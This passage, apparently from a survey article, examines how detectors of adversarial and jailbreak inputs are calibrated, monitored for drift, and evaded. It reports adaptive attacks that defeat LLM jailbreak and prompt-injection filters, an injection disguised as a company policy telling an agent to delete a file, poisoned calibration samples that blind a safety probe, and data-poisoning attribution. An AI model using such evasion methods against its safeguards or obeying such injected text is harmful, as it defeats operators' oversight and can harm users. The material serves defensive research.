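The conversion also assigns scores to FPRs too low to estimate reliably from the data. By Berlin's own rule, the 59,706 benign payments used for fitting can establish an FPR to within 50% only down to about 0.03%. Below the lowest observed rate, the method has no data and extends the line to keep the scores in order. The test also used a single model and a random split of one collection, so it shows that the conversion works when benign inputs stay the same, but not how well it works after a real retraining or a change in customers. Cisco writes that the method does not replace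 fresh benign data or drift monitoring.

### Choosing the new calibration sample

Recent traffic is the natural source of fresh benign data, but a strict FPR target requires a lot of it. To estimate a 0.1% FPR to within 25% of its value, an operator needs about 64,000 benign inputs. Collecting them takes under two hours at a million inputs a day but about a week at 10,000 a day, and traffic may change again during that week.

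Recent traffic may also contain unnoticed attacks, which usually raise the threshold and push the realised FPR below its target. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) points out that attacks can instead raise the FPR above the target if they score lower than benign inputs.

An attacker who can place prompts in the calibration sample needs very few to raise the threshold. Shire and Kim added harmful prompts that the probe scored highly to a sample of 1,000. With ten of them, or 1%, the probe caught between 0.6% and 1.7% of harmful prompts at the reset threshold. A 1% false-positive target allows about ten scores at or above the threshold, and the planted prompts accounted for all of them. Five planted prompts lowered TPR by at least ten percentage points in four of the nine comparisons.

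Operators can skip the sorting and set the new threshold to flag the same share of all traffic as before only while the share of attacks stays constant. When Shire and Kim let harmful prompts rise from 1% to 5% of traffic during an update, the extra attacks filled the fixed quota of flags. The FPR fell to between 12% and 31% of its target in the seven comparisons on one of their two datasets, and the TPR fell to between 20.5% and 32.0% across both datasets.

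A safer approach is to check the highest scores by hand, because only they affect the threshold. The earlier example had 500 unnoticed attacks among 50,000 inputs and allowed 38 scores above the threshold. A reviewer who starts with the highest score would reach the right threshold after about 540 inputs. At 21.4 seconds per input, the time Layman and Roden's slower group took per alarm, that would take a little over three hours. This works only if the reviewer can recognise the attacks. A stored set of benign prompts that outsiders can't alter is a useful second reference.

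### Drift alarms

Operators can't do this every day, so many use drift detectors, which compare recent inputs or scores with older ones and raise an alarm when the two differ. These detectors also produce false positives. A daily test with a 5% false-alarm rate has a 79% chance of raising at least one alarm in 30 days of unchanged traffic. Dividing the 5% by 30, known as the Bonferroni correction, reduces that chance to about 5% but makes small changes harder to detect.

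The false-alarm rate also depends on the choice of drift test. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) ran several tests for 30 days on data that did not change. The population stability index, which compares two histograms, raised an alarm nearly every day when it had fewer than 200 samples. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which uses the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, gave the best balance between false alarms and sensitivity. Maximum mean discrepancy rarely raised a false alarm but missed almost all of a large, deliberate shift.

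Monitors for safety classifiers involve similar trade-offs. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) compared three monitors, each calibrated to allow false alarms on 30% of unchanged streams. One, adapted from an existing method, raised an alarm on all 90 of those streams. Of the other two, the one that detected attack campaigns earlier also raised more false alarms. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) reports that safe prompts from different subject areas have slightly different scores. A monitor may therefore raise an alarm when more students and fewer programmers use a service, even if the FPR has hardly changed.

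The attack detector's own alarm count is a more direct signal, but an operator has to inspect the alarms to interpret it. In the one-million-input example, a detector with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 0.1% raises about 1,900 alarms a day, of which 47% are real. If the count rises to 2,900, the FPR may have doubled, in which case only 31% of the alarms would be real, or there may be about 1,100 more attacks, in which case about 66% would be. Checking a random 100 alarms would usually show which has happened in under an hour.

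## What happens when the attacker knows about the detector?

An attacker who knows about a detector can look for inputs that fool the model and also score below the detector's threshold. This doesn't change the false-positive rate, because the operator set the threshold using benign inputs. In the earlier bell-curve example, a threshold of 2.33 gave an FPR of 1% and caught 95% of attacks. If the attacker can alter every attack until it scores below 2.33, the TPR falls to zero while the FPR stays at 1%. The calibration guarantees still hold because they don't cover attacks.

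The operator may not notice when attackers start evading the detector. In the one-million-input example, a detector with an FPR of 1% raised 10,890 alarms a day, of which 900 were real. Losing those 900 would lower the count by only 8%. At an FPR of 0.01%, the count would drop from about 1,000 to 100, but the operator couldn't tell from the count alone whether the attackers were evading the detector or had given up.

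Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on detectors that use a language model's internal activations, in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*. They set each detector's threshold to give a 5% false positive rate (FPR) on 200 benign prompts. The ordinary attacks used GCG, which computes a string of characters to add to a harmful request. The adaptive attacks also optimized the string to lower the score of the detector being attacked. The table includes three detectors that Tehabsim and colleagues tested, along with SaP, which flags prompts whose activations leave a region classed as safe, and HSF, a small classifier attached to the model's last layer.

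| Detector | TPR, ordinary attack, Llama-2 | TPR, adaptive attack, Llama-2 | FPR, Llama-2 | TPR, adaptive attack, Vicuna | FPR, Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | 83% | 4% | 9% | 0% | 5% |
| SaP | 73% | 0% | 6% | 0% | 8% |
| GradSafe | 71% | 12% | 3% | 0% | 4% |
| HSF | 38% | 28% | 4% | 0% | 7% |
| MTK | 95% | 76% | 5% | 85% | 4% |

The false positive rates stay fairly close to 5%, varying about as much as expected with such small samples, but four of the five detectors become nearly useless.

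MTK does much better, but Zhang and colleagues were testing their own detector. Its score depends on the rank order of a prompt's neighbours, which an attack cannot optimise directly, so they attacked an approximation, and a better attack may exist. After Tehabsim and colleagues recalibrated MTK, it also missed most SAA prompts on three of four models, although those prompts were not designed to evade it.

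### The first adaptive tests

Researchers have known since the early days of adversarial-example detection that an attacker may know about the detector. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten image detectors against attackers with different amounts of knowledge about the detector.

Six of the ten detectors performed much worse than their developers believed, even when the attacker was unaware of them, because Carlini and Wagner used a stronger attack. One detector, which reads the classifier's intermediate layers, caught 99% of attacks made with simple methods. Against the Carlini–Wagner method, the best version Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% at an FPR of 28%. On a service where one input in a thousand is an attack, about 0.3% of that version's alarms would be real.

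An attacker with full knowledge of the detectors evaded all ten. Carlini and Wagner also measured how much larger the alterations had to be, since a detector might still help if it forced attackers to make visible changes. Five detectors made no difference, three made a slight difference, and two helped only on simple images.

The detector that was hardest to evade classifies an image many times with random parts of the network switched off, and flags the image if the predictions vary. It still caught 60% of the images altered by the first adaptive attack, but a redesigned attack succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10, the alterations had to be about five times larger than without the detector, but people still could not see them.

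Keeping a detector's parameters secret gave little protection. Carlini and Wagner trained two copies of one defence on different halves of the data and attacked only the first. Of the resulting images, 98% also worked against the second. The alterations were only 4% larger than those the same kind of attack needed against an undefended classifier.

### Success at a fixed false-positive rate

Later detectors reportedly withstood most adaptive attacks or caught nearly all known attacks. In *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) re-examined four detectors that nobody had yet broken. They observed that earlier attacks often went further than necessary to evade the detector but failed to fool the classifier, or the reverse. Orthogonal projected gradient descent and a simpler variant they tried both avoid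 much of this waste.

An attack counted as a success only if the classifier gave the attacker's chosen label and the detector passed the image. For the first three detectors, the table shows the better of the two variants. Bryniarski and colleagues attacked the fourth with only the orthogonal version, to save computing time. The smaller limit allowed each pixel value to change by up to 1% of the brightness range, and the larger by up to about 3%.

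| What the detector examines | Success rate implied by the original tests | Smaller limit, FPR 5% | Smaller limit, FPR 50% | Larger limit, FPR 5% | Larger limit, FPR 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traces of weaknesses planted to lure attackers | 2% | 100% | 93% | 100% | 92% |
| Activity in the classifier's dense layers | At most 13% | 83% | 44% | 100% | 87% |
| Disagreement with a second, transformed classifier | At most 9% | 93% | 77% | 100% | 98% |
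| Statistical links between neighbouring pixels | 3% | 99% | 54% | 100% | 62% |

Flagging half of all images at random would stop half of the attacks, at an FPR of 50%. With the larger limit, all four detectors stopped fewer than half at that FPR, so no usable threshold would have made them effective. The result for the neighbouring-pixel detector is less direct than the others, because Bryniarski and colleagues had to rebuild it and replaced its original classifier with a neural network.

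When an attack fails, either the detector is robust or the attack is weak. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, by Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, describes a test for weak attacks. The test modifies the classifier so that an adversarial example certainly exists near each test image, then checks whether the attack finds it. When the defence includes a detector, the attack must pass two versions of the test. In the first, the adversarial example evades the detector. In the second, the attack must find an example that the detector flags, which exposes attacks that ignore the detector. The attacks used in 11 of 13 published evaluations failed these tests, and stronger attacks broke all 11 defences.

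### Where detectors stand now

The best recent image result comes from training a detector on attacks designed to evade it. *Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) adds a second classifier, the verifier, and trains it to recover the true label of images built to mislead both classifiers. The detector flags an image if the verifier assigns a low probability to the first classifier's label. The realised FPR was between 5.1% and 5.6%. The table gives the TPR at an FPR of 5%, with each attack designed for the detector it faced.

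| Image collection | Best of four older detectors | Verifier, limit on each pixel value | Verifier, limit on the total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.6% | 38.8% | 2.7% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 2.4% | 41.7% | 2.4% |
| STL-10 (larger photographs) | 0.2% | 46.9% | 62.0% |

The verifier had trained only on attacks that changed each pixel value by at most 8/255. When the attack instead limited the total change to a Euclidean distance of 3, the verifier caught almost nothing on CIFAR-10 and SVHN but did better on STL-10. Image size may explain the difference. Changing every value of a 32-by-32 CIFAR-10 or SVHN image by 8/255 gives a distance of about 1.7, so the new limit allowed larger alterations than any in training. For a 96-by-96 STL-10 image, the same change gives 5.2, so the new limit was stricter.

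Even on the kind of attack it was trained to detect, the verifier caught only 22% to 29% of attacks at a false positive rate of 1%. If one input in a thousand were such an attack, only 2% to 3% of the inputs it flagged would be attacks. The verifier relied mostly on having evasive images in its training data. Without them, its AUROC on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.82 to 0.01, so it scored nearly every attack as more benign than nearly every benign image.

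Adaptive tests are becoming more common but are not yet standard. *GraphRectify* (2026) includes four attacks designed to evade the detector in every final comparison, while Wan and Yang tested VoteAlign with attacks that targeted only the classifier. An attacker with full knowledge of the detector can't always reduce the TPR to zero. Falcon's lowest TPR under an adaptive attack was 52%, at an FPR of 5%.

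*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences that protect language models against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but attacks tailored to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Four of the 12 were filters that screen text. An automated search with access to each filter's score succeeded more than 90% of the time against ProtectAI's detector, Meta's Prompt Guard and Google's Model Armor, and 71% of the time against PIGuard.

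Many of the successful injections read like ordinary office messages. In one, the attacker claimed that company policy required staff to delete a temporary file whenever they moved a calendar appointment. Nasr and colleagues argue that the filters could not catch such texts without flagging many more harmless ones. Lowering the threshold therefore works poorly against an adaptive attacker, who chooses attacks that resemble the messages the operator needs to let through.

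Adding different kinds of detector might help, because the attacker has to evade all of them with one input. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) makes this argument after reviewing a study in which adaptive attacks defeated each of eight defences against prompt injection more than half the time. But Nasr and colleagues also got past combinations of filters.

Checking the model's output has worked better. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), the strongest defences that relied on the model itself failed after 247 to 277 rounds of adaptive attack, while an output filter allowed no leaks in 15,000 attacks. Output filters can still fail, as Anthropic found when attackers used code words to get past a classifier that checked its model's answers.

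### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

Tramèr (2021) proves in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that a detector robust to alterations of size *d* can be turned into a classifier robust to alterations of size *d*/2, if computing time doesn't matter. This is a theoretical reason to doubt strong claims about detection, which many researchers had turned to because it seemed easier than classifying altered images correctly.

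Here the detector and the model it protects form one system, which either rejects an image or accepts it and gives it a label. The system is robust at distance *d* for a clean image *x* if it meets two conditions:

- It accepts *x* and labels it correctly.
- It rejects or correctly labels every other image within distance *d* of *x*.

Now suppose an attacker changes *x* into *z*, at most *d*/2 away. The new classifier sees only *z* and works as follows:

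1. Run the system on *z*. If it accepts *z*, return its label.
2. If it rejects *z*, search all images within *d*/2 of *z* for one that it accepts, and return that image's label.
3. If there is no such image, guess.

If the system accepts *z* in step 1, the label is correct, because *z* is within *d* of *x*. If it rejects *z*, the search in step 2 will find an accepted image, because the system accepts *x* and *x* is within *d*/2 of *z*, so the system never reaches step 3. The search may return an image other than *x*, but that image is at most *d*/2 from *z* and therefore at most *d*/2 + *d*/2 = *d* from *x*. Since the system accepted it, its label must be correct.

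This argument fails when the detector produces a false positive by rejecting the clean image *x*. The search may then find nothing, so the classifier has to guess, or it may find an accepted image with the wrong label, because the system is no longer robust for *x*. The first condition is necessary because without it, a detector that rejected everything would count as perfectly robust.

False positives therefore count directly against the new classifier:

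error rate at distance *d*/2 ≤ FPR + (1 − TPR) + error rate on clean images

One published detector for CIFAR-10 had a false positive rate of 20%, missed 19% of attacks and protected a classifier with a 5% error rate. Together these errors affect at most 44% of images, so the construction would give a classifier that is correct on at least 56% of images under attack at half the distance. The best classifier Tramèr knew of was correct on 10%.

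Tramèr did this calculation for 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the claimed results implied a classifier far more robust than any at the time. Feature Squeezing's results, for example, implied an accuracy of at least 67% on ImageNet photographs, compared with 54% for the best known classifier. None of the papers claimed such a breakthrough, so it is more likely that their attacks were too weak. Most had tested only fixed attacks, and Tramèr treated those results as if they covered the worst case, so a paper that claimed only to catch those particular attacks could still be right.

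The theorem doesn't prove that a robust detector is impossible. Step 2 searches every image in a region, which is far too slow for a neural network, so a fast detector could exist even if nobody can build an equally robust fast classifier. But in Tramèr's judgement, nobody in 2021 knew how to gain robustness from extra computation at this stage, and the real obstacle seemed to be a lack of training data.

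The proof also leaves detection a real advantage, because the detector handles alterations twice as large as the classifier does. It requires a distance measure that satisfies the triangle inequality, meaning that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. Tramèr notes that the usual measure for a patch stuck onto an image fails this requirement. Many jailbreak prompts have no clean original to measure a distance from.

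### Attacks on the error control

Evading a detector doesn't change its false-positive rate, but an attacker can also try to cause false alarms. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is vulnerable because its cut-off depends on the whole batch. Suppose a batch has ten inputs and a target false discovery rate of 10%, and the smallest p-value is 0.015 while the others are above 0.2. The limit for the first rank is 0.01, so there are no alarms. If an attacker alters one of the other inputs so that its p-value becomes 0.001, the input at 0.015 moves to the second rank, where the limit is 0.02, and the procedure flags both. With a fixed threshold, altering one input can cause at most one extra alarm.

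Chen and colleagues simulated batches of 1,000 p-values, 900 of them benign, with a target of 10% for the expected share of alarms that are false. Changing a single benign p-value raised that share to 75% when the real signals' scores averaged one standard deviation above the benign ones, and to 14% when they averaged two standard deviations above. Weak signals produce few alarms or none, so one added false alarm can make up most of the total.

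Chen and colleagues tested conformal p-values on batches of 1,000 card payments, of which 100 were fraudulent. Changing 20 p-values raised the average share of alarms that were false from 9% to 31% and the number of alarms from 58 to 89. The payments whose p-values were changed accounted for 20 of the 31 extra alarms. The attacker in these experiments sees every p-value and knows which ones belong to benign inputs. Chen and colleagues argue that not knowing the labels would make little difference when most inputs are benign. However, few outsiders could see the p-values.

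An attacker can also target calibration if the calibration set comes from live traffic. Shire and Kim's test with planted prompts showed that a few high-scoring inputs can raise the threshold so far that most attacks pass. Lowering the threshold to cause false alarms takes far more effort. If an attacker fills a share *f* of the calibration set with low-scoring inputs, the FPR on genuine inputs rises from *α* to about *α*/(1 − *f*), so doubling it would require filling half of the set.

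An attacker can much more easily send harmless inputs that look like attacks. A flagged decoy is a false positive because it does not attack the model, even though somebody built it with hostile intent. Zhang and colleagues tested detectors on harmless prompts that contain alarming words, with thresholds set for a 5% FPR on ordinary prompts. SelfDefend, which asks a second language model to judge each prompt, flagged 55% of them, and HSF flagged 32%. MTK flagged only 2%, but a quarter of its benign reference prompts were of this kind. Nobody had optimised the test prompts to set off these detectors, so a determined attacker could probably trigger false positives at higher rates.

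At 1,000 such prompts a day, SelfDefend's operator would get 550 extra alarms. If an analyst had to review each one and took 21.4 seconds, as Layman and Roden's slower group did, the reviews would take more than three hours. The operator might then add exceptions to reduce the alarms, and an attacker could later use those exceptions to get real attacks past the detector.

Attackers can also use decoys to disrupt a service for other users. When Liu replayed harmless office tasks, one false alarm was enough to end a task. An attacker who cannot make an AI agent obey a hidden instruction could still place attack-like text on a web page and stop every agent that reads it. Limiting the number of alarms per client would not help, because the text reaches the detector through innocent users. Removing the flagged passage and letting the task continue would do less damage than stopping the task.

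### Attackers with less knowledge

Defenders can reply that few real attackers resemble the ones in these experiments. Many don't know which detector a service uses, see only its final answers, and can send only a limited number of queries. A non-adaptive test may represent such attackers quite well. Nasr and colleagues partly agree, writing that filters can still block some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks.

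Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 daily attacks in the one-million-input example come from people who can always evade the detector, which catches 90% of the rest. At an FPR of 0.01%, it raises 810 real alarms and about 100 false ones. The TPR falls from 90% to 81%, but precision falls only from 90% to 89%. The detector is still useful against most attacks, and its alarms are still worth investigating.

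However, attackers may need less knowledge than this reply assumes. Nasr and colleagues also attacked MELON, which runs an agent a second time without the user's request and checks whether it takes the same actions. Their search succeeded 76% of the time without information about MELON and 95% of the time with full knowledge of it. They held a contest with more than 500 participants, who collectively succeeded in every scenario despite having limited information and feedback.

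Limiting queries helps more when the attacker has to learn from the service itself. An attack that needs about 250 rounds is much harder if the operator suspends an account after a few alarms. But the attacker can open more accounts or practise on a downloaded copy of a public filter such as Prompt Guard. Once one person finds a prompt that works, others can use it with a single query.

Skilled attackers may also do more harm than other attackers. If each of the 100 evasive attacks in the example does ten times as much damage as an ordinary one, they account for more than half of the total damage. The detector would still catch 81% of attacks, but stopping all of those before they did any damage would prevent only 43% of the total.

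## How reliably can an attack's method or origin be read from its traces?

In laboratory tests, classifiers often correctly identify the algorithm behind an adversarial example, provided that the input is an attack and the algorithm is one they were trained to recognize. On a real service, both conditions often fail, because most flagged inputs may be benign and some attacks will be new. Identifying the person who used the algorithm is harder still, because different attackers can produce exactly the same attack.

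### Why attacks leave traces

Each attack algorithm searches for a harmful alteration in its own way, which affects the alteration it produces. For example, Goodfellow and colleagues' one-step method makes a change of the same size at every pixel, while the Carlini–Wagner method keeps its alteration as small as possible. A universal attack computes one alteration for many images, so the same pattern recurs across them.

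An attribution classifier learns these patterns from labelled examples, but the alteration is far fainter than the picture around it. Souri, Khorramshahi and colleagues (2021) measured this effect in *Identification of Attack-Specific Signatures in Adversarial Examples*, using five attacks and clean images from CIFAR-10. Their classifier was right 57.5% of the time when given only the finished image, and 94.2% of the time when also given the exact alteration.

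The exact alteration isn't available after a real attack, so Souri and colleagues trained a second network to reconstruct the clean image. Subtracting this reconstruction from the received image leaves a residual that approximates the alteration. Given both the image and the residual, the classifier again reached 94.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10. On Tiny ImageNet, a more varied dataset, adding the residual raised accuracy from 59.4% to 85.5%.

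The residual made an even bigger difference to false positives. From the image alone, the classifier attributed 88% of clean CIFAR-10 images to an attack. With the residual, it attributed none of them to an attack, and only 0.3% of clean Tiny ImageNet images. If it ran on every input in the one-million-input example, an error rate of 0.3% would still mean about 3,000 false attributions a day.

### Naming the method and the targeted model

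Two studies from 2021 began this line of work. Dotter and colleagues used a classifier to distinguish between three attack algorithms. *Attribution of Gradient Based Adversarial Attacks for Reverse Engineering of Deceptions*, by Goebel, Bunk and colleagues, used the one-step method and projected gradient descent at several strengths against two image classifiers, VGG16 and ResNet50. This produced 12 kinds of attack to identify, with "untampered" as a thirteenth possible answer.

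*PRAT* (Ambati, Akhtar and colleagues, 2023) presents a much larger collection of over 180,000 altered images from 13 attacks on three image classifiers. *Unraveling Adversarial Examples against Speaker Identification* (Joshi, Thebaud and colleagues, 2024) applies the same kind of test to voice recordings altered to fool speaker-recognition systems.

| Study | What the classifier had to name | Possible answers | Accuracy by guessing | Measured accuracy |
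|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dotter and colleagues | Algorithm, CIFAR-10 | 3 | 33% | 50% to 78% |
| Dotter and colleagues | Algorithm, MNIST digits | 3 | 33% | 66% to 100% |
| Goebel and colleagues | Algorithm, settings and target, or "untampered" | 13 | 8% | 77% to 93% |
| Souri and colleagues | Attack, or "clean" | 6 | 17% | 86% to 94% |
| Ambati and colleagues | Attack | 13 | 8% | 80.14% |
| Ambati and colleagues | Family of attacks | 3 | 33% | 84.72% |
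| Joshi and colleagues | Attack | 8 | 12.5% | 86.48% |
| Joshi and colleagues | Targeted model | 4 | 25% | 72.28% |

All of these results are well above guessing, but they depend heavily on which attacks are included. Four of PRAT's 13 attacks are ordinary degradations: random noise, salt-and-pepper noise, blur and reduced contrast. The classifier recognised these almost perfectly. Assuming it got all four right, it averaged about 71% on the other nine. It most often confused DeepFool, NewtonFool and Carlini–Wagner, which make very small alterations tailored to the image. Larger alterations were easier to identify. Accuracy on the one-step method rose from 74.9% when pixel values changed by 2 (out of 255) to 94.5% when they changed by 16.

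The four degradations also occur in harmless photographs. PRAT has no benign class, so its results don't show how often a harmless blurred photograph would be reported as a blur attack.

Mistaking one variant of an algorithm for another matters less to an analyst who wants to identify only the algorithm. The eight attacks on speaker identification combine four algorithms with different ways of measuring the size of the alteration. The classifier recognised only 42% of the projected-gradient attacks that limited the Euclidean size, but it mostly mistook the rest for the same algorithm with a limit on the sum of the changes. An attack's settings can be harder to recover than its algorithm. Dotter and colleagues could not tell apart three settings of DeepFool, whichever model the attack had targeted.

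The targeted model also leaves a trace, but similar models are easy to confuse. Joshi and colleagues' classifier did best on attacks against the one network with a very different design; the other three were variants of ResNet34. In one of Goebel and colleagues' tests, the classifier misattributed 74.6% of the weakest one-step attacks on VGG16 to the same attack on ResNet50. The attack algorithm's trace carries over better from one target to another. Ambati and colleagues identified the algorithm with 67% to 74% accuracy when they trained on attacks against one model and tested on attacks against another, compared with 73% to 75% when the target stayed the same.

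### A name for every false alarm

In the one-million-input example, a detector with an FPR of 1% flags 900 attacks and 9,990 benign inputs a day. A closed-set attributor would attribute every one of those benign inputs to an attack. If it named 80.14% of the real attacks correctly, as in PRAT, only about 721 of its 10,890 answers would be right, or 6.6%. Naming every real attack correctly would raise that to only 8.3%, because the benign inputs would still be misattributed.

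Joshi and colleagues trained a separate detector that could run before the attributor. Its equal error rate was 6.34%, meaning that at one threshold it flagged 6.34% of benign recordings and missed the same share of attacks. If a service received a million recordings a day, including 1,000 attacks, the detector would send about 63,000 benign recordings and 937 attacks to the attributor. The attribution accuracy of 86.48% excludes benign recordings.

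Adding "untampered" to the classifier's possible answers helps, but overall accuracy is a poor measure of how much. Goebel and colleagues tried three versions of their classifier. The first took the raw pixels as input, the second took the image after a filter that brings out fine detail, and the third took only counts of how often each pair of brightness values occurred side by side.

| Input to the classifier | Accuracy over 13 answers | Clean images given an attack's name |
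|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 92.8% | 13.6% |
| Filtered for fine detail | 76.6% | 8.1% |
| Counts of neighbouring values | 83.5% | 5.9% |

The version with the highest average accuracy also made the most false attributions. Clean images were only one of 13 equally weighted classes, so even a high error rate on them barely lowered the average.

False attributions can also look consistent. The version of the classifier that took pixels as input labeled 11.0% of all clean images as the same attack, the weakest one-step attack on VGG16. If the 9,990 benign inputs were divided among the attack names in the same proportions, about 8,100 of them would carry that label. An analyst could easily attribute them to one persistent attacker, when the shared label came from a single bias in the classifier.

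### Answering "unknown"

Open-set attribution needs a rule for when not to name an attack method. The usual rule is to return "unknown" if the classifier's highest class probability falls below a threshold. This should happen both for benign inputs that the detector flagged by mistake and for attacks whose methods are not among the classifier's classes.

For benign inputs, an operator can set this threshold in the same way as a detector's. The calibration set must consist of benign inputs that the detector has flagged, because only those reach the attributor. To guarantee with 95% confidence that at most 1% of flagged benign inputs receive an attribution, the Neyman–Pearson rule requires at least 299 calibration inputs. If the detector's FPR is 1%, the operator must screen about 30,000 benign inputs to collect that many.

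If this rule named an attack for 1% of the flagged benign inputs in the example (about 100 a day) and for half of the flagged attacks (450 a day), about 82% of the 550 named inputs would be real attacks, though some of those could be given the wrong name. Assuming that half of the attacks would be named may be optimistic. Whatever made a benign input look like an attack to the detector may also make the attributor confident. The threshold would then have to be very strict to exclude 99% of the benign inputs, and fewer attacks would pass it.

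Unseen methods are a harder problem because nobody can collect a calibration set of them. Operators can set the threshold to keep, say, 95% of known attacks, but that limits only how many known attacks go unnamed, not how often the classifier gives a new method a known method's name. The best available check is to leave known methods out of the training data one at a time and see how often the classifier gives them another method's name.

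In a limited test of this kind, Ambati and colleagues trained a classifier on some attacks and had it identify the family of others. It chose the correct family out of three 57.2% of the time. It could not answer "unknown", so it named a wrong family the other 42.8% of the time. The researchers write that identifying new attacks remains challenging.

In *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images*, Livne, Jevnisek and Avidan (2026) show in more detail how rejection fails in a related task, recognising which AI image generator made a picture. They randomly divided 27 generators into 17 known and ten unseen ones, repeating the split five times. The small network they trained was right 95.8% of the time on the known generators. They then set the rejection threshold to keep 95% of images from known generators and measured how often the network rejected images from each unseen one.

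| Unseen generator | Images rejected as unknown |
|---|---|
| Imagen 4 | 99% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 96% |
| Midjourney 7 | 69% |
| SDXL | 41% |
| SDXL Juggernaut (a modified SDXL) | 18% |
| DALL·E 3 | 3% |
| Midjourney 6 | 3% |

The network gave a known generator's name to 97% of the images from DALL·E 3 and Midjourney 6. Similarity between related generators explains part of this, since Midjourney 7 was among the known generators when Midjourney 6 was not, and modified versions of SDXL were also hard to reject. It doesn't obviously explain the result for DALL·E 3. Some of these figures come from only one or two of the five random divisions, but the range is too wide for a single average to describe. Attacks and generators leave different traces, so these percentages don't apply to attack attribution, but the same kind of failure could occur there, especially when a new attack modifies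 an old one.

Livne and colleagues also showed that a trace can be copied. They took the fine detail from one generator's images and added it to real photographs, plain grey images and pictures from other generators. As they made the added detail stronger, the network more often attributed the images to that generator. Someone might exploit this to frame another source, although the study did not test deliberate attempts to deceive the network.

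### Different attackers, the same attack

Even a perfect reading of the traces may not identify an attacker. Choi, Ma and Alfeld (2026), in *SHERLOC*, describe an attacker by three characteristics: what they know or believe about the model, which changes they can make, and what they want to achieve. They prove that for linear models, which multiply each input value by a fixed weight and add up the results, an attack does not determine these characteristics. Even if the defender knows two of them, some choice of the third makes the observed attack the best one available. The part of the proof that varies the attacker's aim requires a model with as many outputs as inputs.

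A small example shows how two attackers can coincide. Suppose a defender sees someone raise one input value by 3 and another by 1. Attacker A believes the first value has three times the weight of the second and finds both equally easy to change. Attacker B believes the weights are equal but finds the first value easier to change. If *a* and *b* are the two changes, their problems could be:

A: make 3*a* + *b* as large as possible, with *a*² + *b*² ≤ 10

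B: make *a* + *b* as large as possible, with *a*²/3 + *b*² ≤ 4

The best solution to both is *a* = 3 and *b* = 1. Watching more attacks wouldn't help, because the weights are the same for every input and each attacker would make the same change every time.

The SHERLOC program searches for an attacker whose best attacks are as close as possible to the observed ones. Choi and colleagues score the result in two ways. The reproduction score is 1 if the inferred attacker produces exactly the observed attacks and 0 if it does no better than the starting guess. The recovery score is 1 if an inferred characteristic matches the real attacker's, 0 if it is only as close as the starting guess, and negative if it is further away. The table gives both scores for capability, meaning the changes the attacker can make.

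| Model and data | Reproduction | Recovery of capability |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, simulated, 2 input values | at least 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Linear, simulated, 16 input values | at least 0.95 | 0.07 |
| Linear, energy data | 1 | −5.0 to −6.4 |
| Linear, breast-cancer data | 1 | −11.7 |
| Polynomial, simulated, 16 input values | at least 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Polynomial, handwritten digits | 0.98 | 0.19 to 0.49 |

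On the energy and breast-cancer data, the program explained every attack but was still badly wrong about the attacker. In the simulated linear tests, it even had some correct information about the attacker's capability in advance. Polynomial models reveal more because the effect of changing a value depends on the input, so attacks on different inputs provide different information. But the attacker's beliefs were still hard to recover, and observing 5,000 attacks instead of 100 raised the score for recovering them only from about 0.47 to 0.50.

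An inaccurate inference about the attacker can still be useful for defence. On the digits data with a linear model, Choi and colleagues trained against the inferred attacker and obtained 95% to 97% of the improvement that knowing the real one would have given, even though the recovery score for the attacker's beliefs was only about 0.1. Defence requires a good prediction of what the attacker will do next, but to accuse someone, an investigator must rule out everyone else who might have done the same. Even a recovery score of 1 for each of beliefs, abilities and aims would not rule them out, because two people who shared all three would be indistinguishable.

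### Tracing harm to training data

Attribution can also work back from a model's error to the training data that caused it. *UTrace* (Rose, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) does this for models that several organisations train together without showing one another their data. One or more of the organisations may contribute poisoned examples. When the finished model makes a suspicious error, UTrace estimates how strongly each training example pushed the model towards that error. It then averages the estimates for each organisation's most influential examples, usually 32 in the image tests, and attributes the error to any organisation whose average exceeds a threshold.

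Rose and colleagues set that threshold using ordinary errors made by models trained on clean data, with a target FPR of 0.1%. This matters because an operator often won't know whether poisoning caused an error. The table shows the results for four attacks on CIFAR-10 classifiers with ten contributors. BadNets plants mislabelled images that carry a trigger pattern, and the subpopulation attack also uses wrong labels. The other two attacks alter images slightly and leave their labels correct.

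| Attack | Guilty contributors accused, one guilty | Guilty contributors accused, four guilty | Highest realised FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.8% | 95.5% | 0.02% |
| Subpopulation | 72.2% | 24.0% | 0.00% |
| Witches' Brew | 50.0% | 0.0% | 0.00% |
| Sleeper Agent | 35.3% | 0.2% | 0.10% |

The system made few false accusations, but it missed most of the subtler attacks when the attacker spread the poisoned data across several contributors. In a test with a modified BadNets attack, its false positive rate reached 0.15%, slightly above the target. An older method, which makes the model "unlearn" each contributor's data in turn, reached 2.47% with the same target. At that rate, an investigation with nine innocent contributors could have up to a 22% chance of accusing at least one of them.

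UTrace can also rank contributors without a threshold. For Witches' Brew, the top-ranked contributor was guilty every time, even with four guilty contributors, when applying the threshold led to no accusations. The ranking therefore retains useful information that the cautious threshold discards. But someone always ranks first, even when the model has simply made a mistake, so accusing the top-ranked contributor would recreate the closed-set problem. Rose and colleagues also assume that the people who report errors are honest, and warn that a malicious client could choose reports to incriminate a contributor.

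### Tracing harm to injected text

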